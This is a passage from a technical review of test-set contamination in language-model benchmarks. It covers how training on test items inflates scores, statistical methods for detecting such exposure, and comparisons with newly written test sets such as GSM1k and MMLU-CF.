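Bordt and colleagues pre-trained small models on web text with questions from seven multiple-choice tests scattered through it, and held out 10,000 comparable questions. They also added test questions partway through the training of an existing model, OLMo-7B. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) studied MATH, which requires written solutions, by pre-training models on copies of the 5,000 problems in its test set, with full solutions. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) examines the effects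 of adding six benchmarks to a Qwen model's fine-tuning data during post-training.

Singh's LeakScale, from September 2026, has the most careful comparison. Each of its 2,048 new programming tasks has four possible values, and a private list determines which one is correct. A model can't work out the answer by reasoning, so a model that hasn't seen the answers scores about 25%, the level of chance. For each model and type of task, Singh trained two adapters (small sets of extra parameters), each on the answers to a different half of the tasks. Every task is therefore its own control, so differences in difficulty don't affect the comparison.

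All these experiments included the answers in training. The table gives the gains.

| Experiment | Model size (parameters) | Copies of each item | Gain on exposed items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bordt and colleagues, pre-training | 124 million | 4, 12 and 144 | 5.9, 14.7 and 54.2 points |
| Bordt and colleagues, pre-training | 1.6 billion | 4, 12 and 144 | 15.6, 30.3 and 43.3 points |
| Bordt and colleagues, OLMo | 7 billion | 4 | 17 points at first |
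| Schaeffer and colleagues, pre-training | 34 to 344 million | Up to 10 | Almost none |
| Schaeffer and colleagues, pre-training | 34 to 344 million | About 100 | Enough to reach the ceiling |
| *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, fine-tuning | 7 billion | 3 | 10.8 points on average |
| Singh, fine-tuning | 7 and 31 billion | 32 | 3.2 to 10.7 points |

The number of copies of a test set in the training data doesn't reliably predict the gain in score unless we also know how much other text the model saw. The MATH test set is about 1.4 million tokens long, and Schaeffer and colleagues' largest model trained on about 7 billion tokens, so 100 copies made up about 2% of its training data. Accidental contamination is unlikely to come close to that share. The sizes of Singh's gains also depend on the settings, which included scaling the adapters to between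 0.28 and 0.44 and generating one set of answers with high randomness. LeakScale is better evidence that exposure raises scores than of how much it would raise them on an ordinary benchmark.

The experiments produced conflicting results on whether the gains persist after rewording. Schaeffer and colleagues' models fell to the level of uncontaminated ones when the researchers rephrased the problems or changed the numbers. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) pre-trained models on paraphrases of MMLU questions and found that the models couldn't answer the original questions. In LeakScale, by contrast, the gains were nearly the same on paraphrased tasks, at 3.2 to 10.3 points. They were smaller but still positive after Singh renamed the parts of the database or program.

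The studies' designs partly explain this. Each LeakScale task has a unique key that stays the same when the wording changes, so a model can still use it to recall the answer, whereas a reworded MATH problem has no such key. Schaeffer and colleagues' models were also so small that they scored close to zero on competition mathematics without contamination. A more capable model might have learned a reusable method from the solutions. The gains from Arabic translations suggest that rewording doesn't always remove the benefit of contamination, at least after concentrated fine-tuning.

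### When exposure matters

Models forget test items if they then train on enough new text. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, a common rule of thumb, a model should train on about 20 tokens per parameter. Bordt and colleagues inserted questions early in the training of a 124-million-parameter model, then continued with five times the recommended amount of clean data. By the end, even questions the model had seen 144 times gave it no measurable advantage. OLMo-7B lost 87% of its 17-point gain from seeing test questions after only 13% of its remaining training. In a related experiment in *Train Once, Answer All*, however, the model kept some advantage on questions inserted 144 times.

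One cause of forgetting is weight decay, a routine setting that shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step. If γ is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay, the direct contribution of an early update is multiplied by (1 − γλ) at each step. With γ = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, about 5% of it remains after 100,000 steps. The experiments showed faster forgetting than this calculation predicts. Bordt and colleagues used the same calculation to estimate that Llama 3 405B had probably forgotten the first 10% of its training data, and OLMo-7B the first 40%.

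Developers now train many models on more than ten times the data that the rule of thumb recommends, so a few early copies of a test question are unlikely to affect the final score. But copies help larger models more. When Bordt and colleagues trained models of different sizes on the same 7 billion tokens, four copies raised accuracy by 5 points in the smallest model and 20 in the largest. Frontier models are far larger than any in these pre-training experiments and train on far more text, so the net effect for them is uncertain.

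The timing and spacing of copies also matter. Wei and colleagues trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens, with up to 256 copies of each test item. One copy was enough to raise accuracy on some tests with the smaller corpus, but the effect was weaker with the larger one. In a separate set of 1-billion-parameter models, items that appeared only in the first quarter of training had no detectable effect, while those in the last quarter had the strongest. For this reason, the *Olmo 3* team concentrated its search on mid-training, a late stage of pre-training. Soofi S's rephrased GPQA questions entered its training at a similarly late stage. Bordt and colleagues found the strongest effect when copies were spread evenly through training. They also found that the effect did not fade completely when a model kept training on the same text instead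 of new material.

Long answers are harder to recall than short ones because a model can go wrong at any token of a written solution, while a multiple-choice question only requires it to pick the right option out of four. The risk grows with temperature, a setting that controls how random each choice of token is. Schaeffer and colleagues found that raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut the scores of their most contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, compared with about 2 for models with little or no contamination.

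Post-training poses the greatest risk because it comes last and uses much less data, so each test item makes up a larger share. In the Qwen experiment, the fine-tuning set had fewer than 14,000 examples, including three copies of each test item. The average score was 53.3%, compared with 42.5% after fine-tuning on a similar amount of clean data and 61.2% after fine-tuning on 1.2 million clean examples. Including the test items therefore raised the score more than half as much as using nearly ninety times as much clean data.

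## Inferring exposure from a model's probabilities and answers

Evaluators can look for signs of exposure in a model even if its developer keeps the training data private. A model may assign higher probabilities to text it trained on, complete that text word for word, or improve less when the prompt includes similar text. The newest test of this kind, from November 2026, works well on small open models but produced no usable results for the five commercial models in its trial.

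### Loss and Min-K% scores

Membership inference is the attempt to decide from a model's behaviour whether a particular text was in its training data. An evaluator scores the text and counts it as seen if the score passes a threshold. Most scores use the model's log-probabilities, so they need grey-box access.

The simplest score is the loss, which is the negative average log-probability of the text's tokens. Training lowers the loss on the training texts, so a low loss suggests exposure. But predictable text, such as a standard legal disclaimer, also has a low loss, whether or not the model trained on that copy. One correction divides the loss by the text's size after compression with zlib, because predictable text compresses well.

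Min-K% scores a text by averaging the log-probabilities of the least likely K% of its tokens. An unseen text usually has a few words that the model gives a very low probability, and training on the text would have raised those probabilities. Suppose a sentence has ten tokens and K is 20. If the two lowest log-probabilities are −8 and −6, the score is −7. After training on the sentence, they might be −3 and −2, for a score of −2.5.

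A refinement called Min-K%++ adjusts for positions where almost any word would be unlikely. In the formula given in *Provable Joint Decontamination for Benchmarking Multiple Large Language Models* (Liu, Zeng and Wei, 2026), each of the lowest K% of tokens contributes (log p − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probability over all possible tokens at that position.

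Researchers usually report the accuracy of a score as its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen seen text scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. By this measure, the scores do badly on pre-training data. Duan and others tested them on Pythia, a family of open models trained on a public corpus called the Pile. Braun (2026) reports in *Excess Separability* that the scores barely distinguished the training texts from held-out texts of the same corpus. The models had seen most of the corpus about once, and near-duplicates make seen and unseen texts harder to tell apart. Fu, Uzuner and colleagues (2025) reviewed 50 papers in *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* and also got results close to random guessing in their own tests. They suggest that models may learn the general distribution of such text without memorising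 individual examples.

Exposure is easier to detect when it is concentrated late in training. When Lau and colleagues averaged Min-K% over whole datasets, its AUC was 0.599 for pre-training data and 0.879 for texts on which they had just fine-tuned the models. The two experiments used different models and datasets, so the difference in AUC is only a rough guide to how much easier detection becomes.

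### Why date and style can imitate membership

Some early papers reported much better results because of how the researchers had chosen the texts. In WikiMIA, a widely used dataset, the seen texts are Wikipedia articles about events before the models' training cutoff, and the unseen ones are about later events. A model trained up to 2023 will give a low probability to the name of a company founded in 2025, so its loss would be higher on the newer articles even if it had never seen the older ones. Das and others, whose work Braun describes, built a classifier that did not use the model at all and still got a high AUC on WikiMIA and similar datasets.

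Differences in style have the same effect. In *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) ran a text-only classifier on seen and unseen texts from different corpora and got an AUC of about 0.95. When they split one corpus at random and trained the model on half of it, the classifier's AUC fell to 0.48–0.54.

A fair comparison therefore needs seen and unseen texts that nobody could tell apart by reading. Splitting a set of questions at random before training guarantees this, but only someone who controls the training can do it. Most benchmarks have no matching set of unseen questions.

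Access to a model's parameters doesn't solve the problem of inferring exposure. Braun trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of open models and corrected for visible differences between the texts. The correction varied more than the results did by chance. Accounting for that variation raised the p-value of the only significant result from 0.0075 to 0.0745. The method found no contamination even in models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated.

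### The order test

Oren and others found a way to test for exposure without a comparison set. Benchmark authors publish their questions in a file, usually in an arbitrary order. A model that never saw the file should be no more likely to favour that order than any other, so a model that does favour it may have learned the order by training on the file.

The evaluator joins the items in their published order and computes the log-probability of the whole sequence, then shuffles the items and computes it again. After B shuffles,

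p = (1 + number of shuffled orders that score at least as high as the published one) / (1 + B).

With 99 shuffles, p is 0.01 if the published order scores higher than all of them, and 0.05 if four match or beat it. For an unexposed model, the published order is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so a p-value of 0.05 or less occurs at most 5% of the time. This is true however the model's probabilities are distributed, so a positive result is hard to dismiss.

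The test detects only exposure to the dataset as a file. It misses paraphrased or reformatted questions, and those that reached the training data one at a time, as Braun points out. It would probably have missed the paraphrased GPQA questions in Soofi S. It can give false alarms if the order of the questions isn't arbitrary, for example if they run from easy to hard or are grouped by topic. Fu and colleagues doubt that the order is arbitrary in coding and reasoning benchmarks. The test also needs log-probabilities, which rules out most commercial models.

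### Pooling evidence across a dataset

One question gives a very weak signal, so LLM Dataset Inference, a method by Maini and others, pools the signals from the hundreds or thousands of questions in a benchmark. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) describe the procedure in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*. The evaluator needs a suspect set, such as a benchmark, and a comparison set from the same distribution that the model has definitely not seen. They compute several membership scores for every text and use some of the texts to learn which combination of scores best separates the two sets. They then run a one-sided t-test on the remaining texts to check whether the suspect set looks more like training data on average, and count a p-value below 0.1 as a detection.

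Suppose exposure raises the combined score by a tenth of a standard deviation. If the scores are normally distributed, a seen text will score higher than an unseen one only about 53% of the time. With 1,000 texts in each set, however, the standard error of the difference between the averages is √(2/1,000), or 0.045 standard deviations. The gap is then 2.2 standard errors, and p is about 0.013. Any other difference between the sets that shifts the scores by the same amount would give the same p-value, so the test can indicate exposure when the benchmark's questions are only slightly more predictable than the comparison texts.

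Post-Hoc Dataset Inference replaces the comparison set with synthetic text. The evaluator trains a separate language model on some of the suspect texts and uses it to write new endings for the others. One classifier learns to distinguish the real endings from the synthetic ones using only the text, and a second also uses membership scores from the suspect model. If the scores improve the classification, that is evidence that the suspect model trained on the real endings.

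CoDeC, short for Contamination Detection via Context, needs no comparison set at all. For each item, the evaluator measures the average log-probability of its tokens with and without other items from the same dataset in the prompt:

Δ = (average log-probability with the other items) − (average log-probability without them).

For an unseen dataset, Δ is usually positive because the other items show the model the format and vocabulary. A model that trained on the dataset has already learned these, and the extra text can interfere with what it memorised. The CoDeC score is the share of items for which the extra text lowers the model's confidence, making Δ negative. A score above 0.8 counts as strong contamination, one below 0.6 as no detection, and anything between as inconclusive.

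### The reliability study

In June 2026, Zarzecki and colleagues published a test of these three methods on 25 models with up to 27 billion parameters. They chose models whose developers had disclosed enough to check the answers. The methods were right in 201 of 335 evaluations, or 60%. The table shows the results by method, with inconclusive ones counted as errors.

| Method | Correct | Main weakness |
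|---|---|---|
| LLM Dataset Inference | 105 of 144 (73%) | Mistakes other differences between the sets for exposure |
| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | 25 of 47 (53%) | Needs more text than most benchmarks contain |
| CoDeC | 71 of 144 (49%) | Can't separate the seen and unseen portions of a dataset |

LLM Dataset Inference did best on the Pythia models, where the seen and unseen texts came from the same parts of the Pile. It was right 28 times out of 32, and all four errors were failures to detect training on web text. But it wrongly reported that all three sizes of OLMo 2 had trained on the training portions of MMLU and DROP. The researchers had used the test portions for comparison and suspect that the two portions differ in difficulty or style. The method also missed a medical benchmark's training questions in all seven medical models that had trained on them.

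Post-Hoc Dataset Inference failed because its synthetic text was unconvincing. When the generator had only 2,000 texts per dataset to work from, a text-only classifier could spot the synthetic endings with an AUC of 0.79 to 0.90, and the membership scores added almost nothing. When the researchers repeated the test with a generator trained on nearly all of each dataset, the text-only AUC fell to near 0.5 and the number of correct answers rose from 12 to 23 out of 32. Few benchmarks have enough text to train such a generator.

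CoDeC gave high scores to every portion of the Pile in the study, seen or unseen, so it was right exactly half the time. It is more useful for broad comparisons, because the Pythia models' pre-training sources scored well above benchmarks the models hadn't trained on.

The overall figure of 60% makes the methods look better than they are in some cases. OLMo 2's developers had trained it on only one of the six benchmark portions tested, the training questions of GSM8K. Always answering "not seen" would have been right 15 times out of 18, compared with 12 for LLM Dataset Inference and 9 for CoDeC. The researchers used default settings throughout, so careful tuning might improve these results.

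They also tried two of the methods on models from Google, Alibaba and Meta whose training data is not fully public. Google's Gemma 3 had the lowest CoDeC scores and was the only family that LLM Dataset Inference didn't flag for GSM8K's training questions. The researchers infer that Google probably didn't train Gemma 3 on those questions. This is weak evidence because the same methods often missed known exposure in other models.

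### Elicited recall and masked options

In elicited recall, evaluators with black-box access give a model the beginning of a test item, or the benchmark's name and format, and check whether it produces the rest. A long, exact completion that is too specific to guess is strong evidence that the text was in the training data, although the model may have learned it from a copy outside the benchmark. Anthropic's comparison of SWE-bench solutions with the reference fixes uses the same idea.

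A failure to recall the text is much less informative. Fu and colleagues cite several studies in which models needed repeated exposure to a text before they could reproduce it word for word. Larger models and longer prompts made recall more likely. Lau and colleagues gave 11 open models the first 50 tokens of each text and measured how much of the next 50 they reproduced exactly. The average AUC for whole datasets was 0.73, and the scores were high mainly for repetitive material such as code. A chat model may also fail because it misunderstands the request.

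In masked-option guessing, a variant for multiple-choice tests, the evaluator hides one wrong option and asks the model to fill it in. A capable model can work out the right answer, but it is unlikely to guess the exact wording of a particular wrong one. *Investigating Data Contamination in Modern Benchmarks for Large Language Models* (2023) reports that ChatGPT reproduced the hidden option exactly in 52% of the MMLU questions tested, and GPT-4 in 57%. Two open models, LLaMa 2-13B and Mistral-7B, did so in 0% and 1%. The researchers had first removed yes-or-no questions, mathematical symbols and options that closely resembled each other.

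Those rates are hard to explain without exposure, but low rates on other tests don't rule it out. GPT-4's rate was 2% on HellaSwag, where the options are whole sentence endings, and a model could have trained on a question and still get a word wrong.

Evaluators can also sample many answers to the same question, because a model that has memorised an answer tends to repeat it. Fu and colleagues warn that this gives false alarms on multiple-choice questions, where answers vary little even without memorisation.

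### The "tells" method

Lau and colleagues adapted the idea behind CoDeC to models that return only text. They give the model the true beginning of a document and check whether the next token it produces is the right one. They then repeat the query with extracts from three similar documents in the same dataset placed in front. Each position in the document gets a value δ:

- δ = +1 if the context turned a wrong prediction into a right one
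- δ = −1 if the context turned a right prediction into a wrong one
- δ = 0 if it made no difference.

The contamination score is the share of changed predictions that the context made worse, or

S = (number of −1s) / (number of +1s and −1s).

In one example, a patent document from the model's training corpus, the context helped at 2 positions and hurt at 11, so S = 11/13 = 0.85. In a newer patent document, it helped at 10 and hurt at 1, so S = 1/11 = 0.09.

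Only about a tenth of positions change at all, and the researchers call these "tells". Picking positions at random would waste about nine-tenths of the queries, so the method looks for places where a token and at least the one before it also occur together in the context. It checks up to 16 of these positions per document, starting with the longest matches, and the researchers found little benefit from checking more. With two queries per position, 100 documents take at most 2 × 16 × 100 = 3,200 queries.

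On 11 open models, the method distinguished seen datasets from unseen ones with an average AUC of 0.952. Three other black-box methods scored between 0.56 and 0.73, while CoDeC, which needs log-probabilities, scored 0.961. With the threshold set to allow about 5% false alarms, the method detected 116 of 129 seen datasets and wrongly flagged 9 of 179 unseen ones. It is much less reliable for a single document, where the AUC was 0.780.

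Most of the unseen datasets were newer than the seen ones, so date could explain part of this result. A classifier that read only the text had an AUC of 0.718. To rule out date, the researchers fine-tuned models on randomly chosen datasets, and the method still scored 0.858. They also trained a small model on GSM8K, on a coding test called MBPP, on both, or on neither. A text classifier can always tell these two tests apart, but the contamination score was high only for tests in the training data (0.53 to 0.64, compared with 0.06 to 0.07 for the others). This is good evidence that the method detects exposure rather than style, at least when exposure is as heavy as it was here.

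### The trial on commercial models

Lau and colleagues then tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, for at most $133 in total. As controls, they used Reddit posts and AIME competition problems from 2026, which the models were unlikely to have seen.

The Claude results were unreliable. The method depends on prefill, which lets the user write the start of the model's reply for the model to continue. Without the added context, about 93% of the Claude models' replies were in the voice of an assistant instead of continuing the document. The models produced the right token at only about 1% of positions. Opus 4.5 got the maximum score of 1.00 on a set of mathematics problems because of three changed predictions in a single document.

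The other three models did continue the text, but their scores on older material weren't clearly higher than on the controls.

| Dataset | Kimi K2.6 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| GSM8K | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| MMLU | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| AIME 2026 (control) | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Reddit 2026 (control) | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

The Wikipedia scores are the most revealing because developers almost always train on Wikipedia, yet DeepSeek-V3 scored lower on it than on either control. If the method can't detect Wikipedia, the low scores for MMLU and GSM8K aren't evidence that the models hadn't seen those tests. The developers of Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro don't specify training cutoffs, so those models may have seen some of the control text.

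The signal weakens as models improve because context can help only where the model would otherwise be wrong. A small model makes many mistakes on unseen text, and the context corrects some of them, which keeps the score low. A strong model predicts familiar kinds of text almost perfectly whether or not it has seen the document, so context changes few predictions and the score depends on few positions. If an evaluator checks 1,600 positions and 10% of the predictions change, the standard error of S is at most √(0.25/160), or about 0.04. If only 1% change, it can be as large as 0.125, which is enough to hide the differences in the table.

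Some providers have also removed prefill from their newer models. The researchers suggest focusing on rarer and harder text, where strong models still make mistakes.

### How many items a test needs

Even a good detector can miss exposure if the benchmark is small. Shihab and colleagues worked out how small is too small. Let e be the detector's standardised separation, which is the difference between its average scores for exposed and unexposed items, divided by the standard deviation for unexposed items. If a fraction α of the items is exposed, the average score for the whole benchmark shifts by αe standard deviations. The standard error of an average over m items is 1/√m standard deviations, so the shift measured in standard errors is

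αe√m.

A one-sided test at the 5% level reports exposure when the average is more than 1.645 standard errors above its expected value for a clean benchmark. For the test to succeed 80% of the time, the true shift must exceed that threshold by another 0.841 standard errors. The total is 2.486, so the evaluator needs

m ≈ (2.486 / (αe))².

With α = 10% and e = 0.5, this gives (2.486/0.05)², or about 2,470 items. Halving the exposed fraction quadruples the number of items needed. Solving for α instead gives the smallest exposed fraction detectable with a benchmark of a given size. For GPQA Diamond, which has 198 items, and e = 0.5, that fraction is 2.486/(0.5 × √198), or about 35%. The table gives this fraction for other cases.

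| Items | e = 0.25 | e = 0.5 | e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 50% | 25% |
| 500 | 44% | 22% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 31% | 16% | 8% |
| 5,000 | 14% | 7% | 4% |

An e of 0.5 is realistic for short questions. When the researchers trained a small Pythia model on four exact copies of questions and answers from SQuAD, e averaged 0.74. It was 0.34 when they scrambled the word order and 0.15 when they included only the answers. With e at 0.15, detecting an exposed fraction of 10% would take about 27,500 items.

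A better detector would raise e, but only up to a limit set by how differently the model behaves on exposed and unexposed items. If the model behaves identically on both, no test of its behaviour can detect exposure, however many items there are.

The formula underestimates how many items are needed when samples are small. In nine experiments with strong signals, it gave sample sizes of 14 to 72 items, which had a 1% to 74% chance of detecting exposure instead of the intended 80%. Shihab and colleagues think the normal approximation is inaccurate at these sizes, though they didn't isolate the cause. The formula was more accurate for the exact SQuAD copies, where it gave 208 to 371 items and the number needed was at most 1.7 times as high. The researchers recommend simulating the actual test on items whose exposure status is known. In eight of the nine experiments, this led to larger samples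 and a detection rate of 79% to 92%. In the ninth, the simulation found no adequate sample size, and a test with the formula's 22 items would have detected exposure 1% of the time.

The formula also assumes that the evaluator knows the average score for unexposed items exactly. If they estimate it from n unexposed items, they must replace m with 1/(1/m + 1/n), which is always smaller than n. With 250 unexposed items, no benchmark would be large enough to detect 10% exposure at e = 0.5.

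### What a negative result can rule out

A report of "no evidence of contamination" means little unless it states what fraction of exposed items the test could have detected. For example, a model might correctly answer 60% of unexposed items and 95% of exposed items on a 198-item benchmark. If a third of the items were exposed, a test using a detector with e = 0.5 would miss the exposure more than 20% of the time, even though the score would be nearly 12 points too high.

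A negative result also applies to only one form of exposure. The order test can rule out that a benchmark entered the training data as an ordered file, but not that it entered as paraphrases. A detector that works on exact copies may miss exposure to the answers alone. Neither a positive result nor overlap found in the training data shows how much exposure raised the score. The ConStat method estimates that increase directly by comparing performance on related tests.

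A negative result is good evidence against substantial exposure when the evaluator has tested the same detector on the same model, using similar items known to be seen and unseen, and found that it would usually have detected the fraction in question. Developers can do this because they know what they trained on, but outsiders generally can't for a closed model. Shihab and colleagues acknowledge that without such items, determining either e or α requires further assumptions.

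Liu and colleagues presume that every question is contaminated, so a lack of evidence does not count as a clean result. Their method keeps only questions whose scores are unusually low compared with those of questions that all the models under comparison are known to have seen. It limits the expected share of contaminated questions in the final set to a level the evaluator chooses. In one experiment with a limit of 10%, it kept 45% of the clean questions, compared with 9% for a simpler version. An evaluator of closed models would still have to find suitable questions that all the models had trained on. Liu and colleagues suggest looking in the public training portions of benchmarks and in the sources that developers disclose.

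## Comparing scores on published and newly written questions

Evaluators can measure inflation directly by writing new questions that match a public test and comparing a model's scores on the two sets. This requires only black-box access, so it works on commercial models. If the two sets are equally hard, the gap between the scores estimates α(q − p), the bias from exposed items. The model from the earlier example, which scored 67% on a partly exposed test, would score about 60% on the new questions.

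Both scores have chance error, so the gap between them is less certain than either score alone. With 1,200 questions in each test and accuracy near 80%, the 95% margin on the gap is about ±3.2 points. A larger sample reduces that margin but doesn't correct for a difference in difficulty between the old and new questions.

### The rebuilt ImageNet test

The method comes from image recognition. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built the new ImageNet and CIFAR-10 test sets mentioned earlier, on which models ranked nearly the same as on the originals. For ImageNet, they took photos uploaded to the same website, Flickr, in a similar period, and paid crowd workers to check the labels under the original instructions. The final set had 10,000 new images.

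Accuracy fell by about 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, a much older one, from 56.5% to 44.0%. The researchers divided each drop into three parts:

- the adaptivity gap, which is the inflation from years of tuning models on the old test
- the distribution gap, which is the difference in difficulty between the old and new sources of images
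- chance error, which was at most about 1 point with 10,000 images.

For a single model, nobody can separate the first two. Across many models, though, tuning should have inflated the newest models' scores most, so those models should have fallen furthest. They actually fell least. The fitted line for ImageNet was

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2,

so a model at 60% on the old test lost 13.6 points and a model at 80% lost 11.4. Recht and his co-authors concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest images from their pool of candidates, they recovered the original accuracies almost exactly. Even a careful copy of a well-documented test can therefore differ in difficulty by enough to lower scores by more than 10 points, with no contamination at all.

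### GSM1k

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, applied the idea to language models. The team at Scale AI, a data-labelling company, built GSM1k to match GSM8K. Writers looked at three GSM8K problems and then, without help from a language model, wrote new ones that took a set number of steps to solve. Other people solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded any on which the answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed this check and a final audit. The team then removed more problems until the answers were about as large as GSM8K's, which left 1,205.

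Three checks compared the newly written GSM1k problems with the published GSM8K ones. People asked to pick the one new problem from a set of five succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 GSM1k problems or 4.1 GSM8K problems, so GSM1k may be slightly easier. Two models that predate GSM8K's publication scored about the same on both sets, but this is a weak check because models that old solve few such problems.

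The models with the largest drops scored 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Nearly all of Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models did worse on GSM1k, while GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop. Models with larger drops also tended to give GSM8K's text a higher probability, which suggests that memorisation was part of the cause. However, the squared rank correlation was only 0.36, so other factors explain much of the variation. Phi-2 dropped 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems, which shows that a model with an inflated score can still have some ability.

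The strongest models may have shown no drop because their developers filtered the data better, or because the models could solve the problems anyway. Zhang and colleagues favour the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for just that one. The bias formula also supports this explanation, since exposure to half the test adds only 1 point if a model solves 97% of unseen problems and 99% of exposed ones. A gap near zero shows that the score isn't much inflated, but the training data may still have included test problems. Leading models scored over 95% on GSM8K by mid-2024, so a comparison with GSM1k could reveal little about their successors.

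### Templates and rewrites

Writing and checking a new test by hand is expensive, so other researchers alter existing questions. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times, under conditions that kept the answer correct, to produce 5,000 variants. Most of the 25 models they tested did better on the originals, though GPT-4o's drop was negligible. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing only the names, which made little difference.

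Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2024) built *MMLU-CF* from multiple-choice questions on public websites. They reworded each question, shuffled the options, and gave each eligible question a 50% chance of having one option replaced with "None of the other choices". GPT-4o scored 73.4% on MMLU-CF, compared with 88.0% on MMLU.

A model may score lower on altered questions because it memorised the originals, because the new questions are harder, or because it is brittle and fails after changes that shouldn't matter. The table gives other explanations for a drop after each kind of change.

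| Change | Test | Explanation other than memorisation |
|---|---|---|
| New names | GSM-Symbolic | Brittleness to wording |
| New numbers | GSM-Symbolic | Harder arithmetic |
| Irrelevant clause | GSM-NoOp, a variant of GSM-Symbolic | An ambiguous question |
| Reworded question | MMLU-CF | Brittleness, or a less clear question |
| "None of the other choices" | MMLU-CF | A harder format |

Difficulty probably explains much of the drop on MMLU-CF. Zhao and colleagues wanted a harder test, so they had GPT-4o rate the difficulty of questions from 0 to 9 and chose mostly those around 6, whereas nearly a third of MMLU's questions were below 4. Other models' scores fell by similar amounts, such as 11.3 points for Gemma 2 27B and 18.6 for Qwen2-72B. The name, which stands for "contamination-free", is also too strong, because models may have trained on the web pages that the questions came from. The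 LeakScale experiment showed that rewording doesn't always remove the benefit of such training.

MMLU-CF has a better way to detect exposure. It published 10,000 questions and kept another 10,000 of similar difficulty private. GPT-4o scored 73.4% on both halves. If a later model does clearly better on the public half, exposure is the most likely cause, since the halves differ in little else.

### Second looks at GSM-Symbolic

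Mirzadeh and his co-authors took their results as a sign that language models match patterns instead of reasoning. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov criticised the statistics behind this claim in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2025). Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez reran the experiment on 20 of the open-weight models in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026). Because the 50 variants of a template are not independent, their analysis gave each template its own baseline difficulty. Only 8 of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change, but with just 100 templates, the analysis could have missed a small drop in the other 12.

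They also found that the variants contained larger numbers than the originals, although the template authors had tried to match them. They measured this by adding the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in each problem. A problem with 6 and 40 scores 0.78 + 1.60 = 2.38, while one with 60 and 400 scores 4.38. After adjusting for this measure, the drop was no longer significant in half of the remaining cases. For five of the eight models, the drop was not significant under any of four other prompt formats. Much of what looked like memorisation or weak reasoning may therefore have come from harder arithmetic or from the prompt.

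The largest drops in the original study were on GSM-NoOp, which adds a clause that shouldn't affect the answer. In one problem, a boy picks kiwis for three days, and five of the kiwis are smaller than average. Many models subtracted those five from the total. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) reports that GPT-4o originally scored 94.9% without such clauses and 63.0% with them. It describes a new trial that also included Claude Opus 4.6, a frontier model at the time, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

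Apple had not released GSM-NoOp, so the new trial used clauses written by Opus 4.6. At first the drop was almost the same as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then checked whether each clause was truly irrelevant and approved only 117 of 945. The models lost 0 to 2 points on those questions, and none of the losses was statistically significant. A sample of 117 leaves a margin of about ±4 points even at 95% accuracy, but there was also no significant drop when Opus 4.6 did the checking and approved about three times as many. This is good evidence that unclear questions caused most of the drop in these models. It provides little evidence about memorisation, because the questions without the extra clause were also newly generated variants.

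### ConStat

A model may score lower on new questions because its published score was inflated or because the new questions are harder. Testing other models can help distinguish the two, since harder questions should lower every model's score. *ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) presents a statistical test based on this idea. It defines contamination as artificially high benchmark performance that doesn't generalise. Training on a test item therefore doesn't count if the improvement carries over to new questions, but choosing the best of a thousand models by test score can count, even if no item leaked into the training data.

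The evaluator gives the suspect model and a set of reference models both the public test and a similar new one, called the reference benchmark. A curve, H, fitted to the reference models' scores, predicts the public score of a normal model from its score on the new test. The estimated inflation is

δ = (public score) − H(new score).

Suppose the suspect model scores 78% on the public test and 69% on the new one, a fall of 9 points. Reference models at about the same level fall by 5 points on average, so we would expect a normal model that scores 69% on the new test to score 74% on the public one. The excess to test is δ = 78 − 74 = 4 points.

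The evaluator tests whether the 4-point gap could be due to chance by bootstrapping, repeatedly drawing random samples, with replacement, from the questions and the reference models and recalculating δ each time. If the standard error is 2 points, the gap is two standard errors and the one-sided p-value is about 0.02. With fewer questions, the standard error might be 4 points and p would be about 0.16, which is too high to support an accusation. A curve works better than a single average because the expected fall can depend on how strong a model is, as it did on ImageNet.

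The choice of new test determines what kind of failure the method can find. Reworded copies can identify models that recall only the exact wording, and new questions of the same kind can identify models that do better on the particular items in the public test. A different benchmark for the same skill can also show a gap, but that gap is the hardest to interpret. Phi-2 scored 36 points higher on GSM8K than predicted from its result on MathQA, another mathematics test. Dekoninck and his co-authors suspect this was partly because GSM8K lets a model write out its reasoning, while their version of MathQA required an immediate answer.

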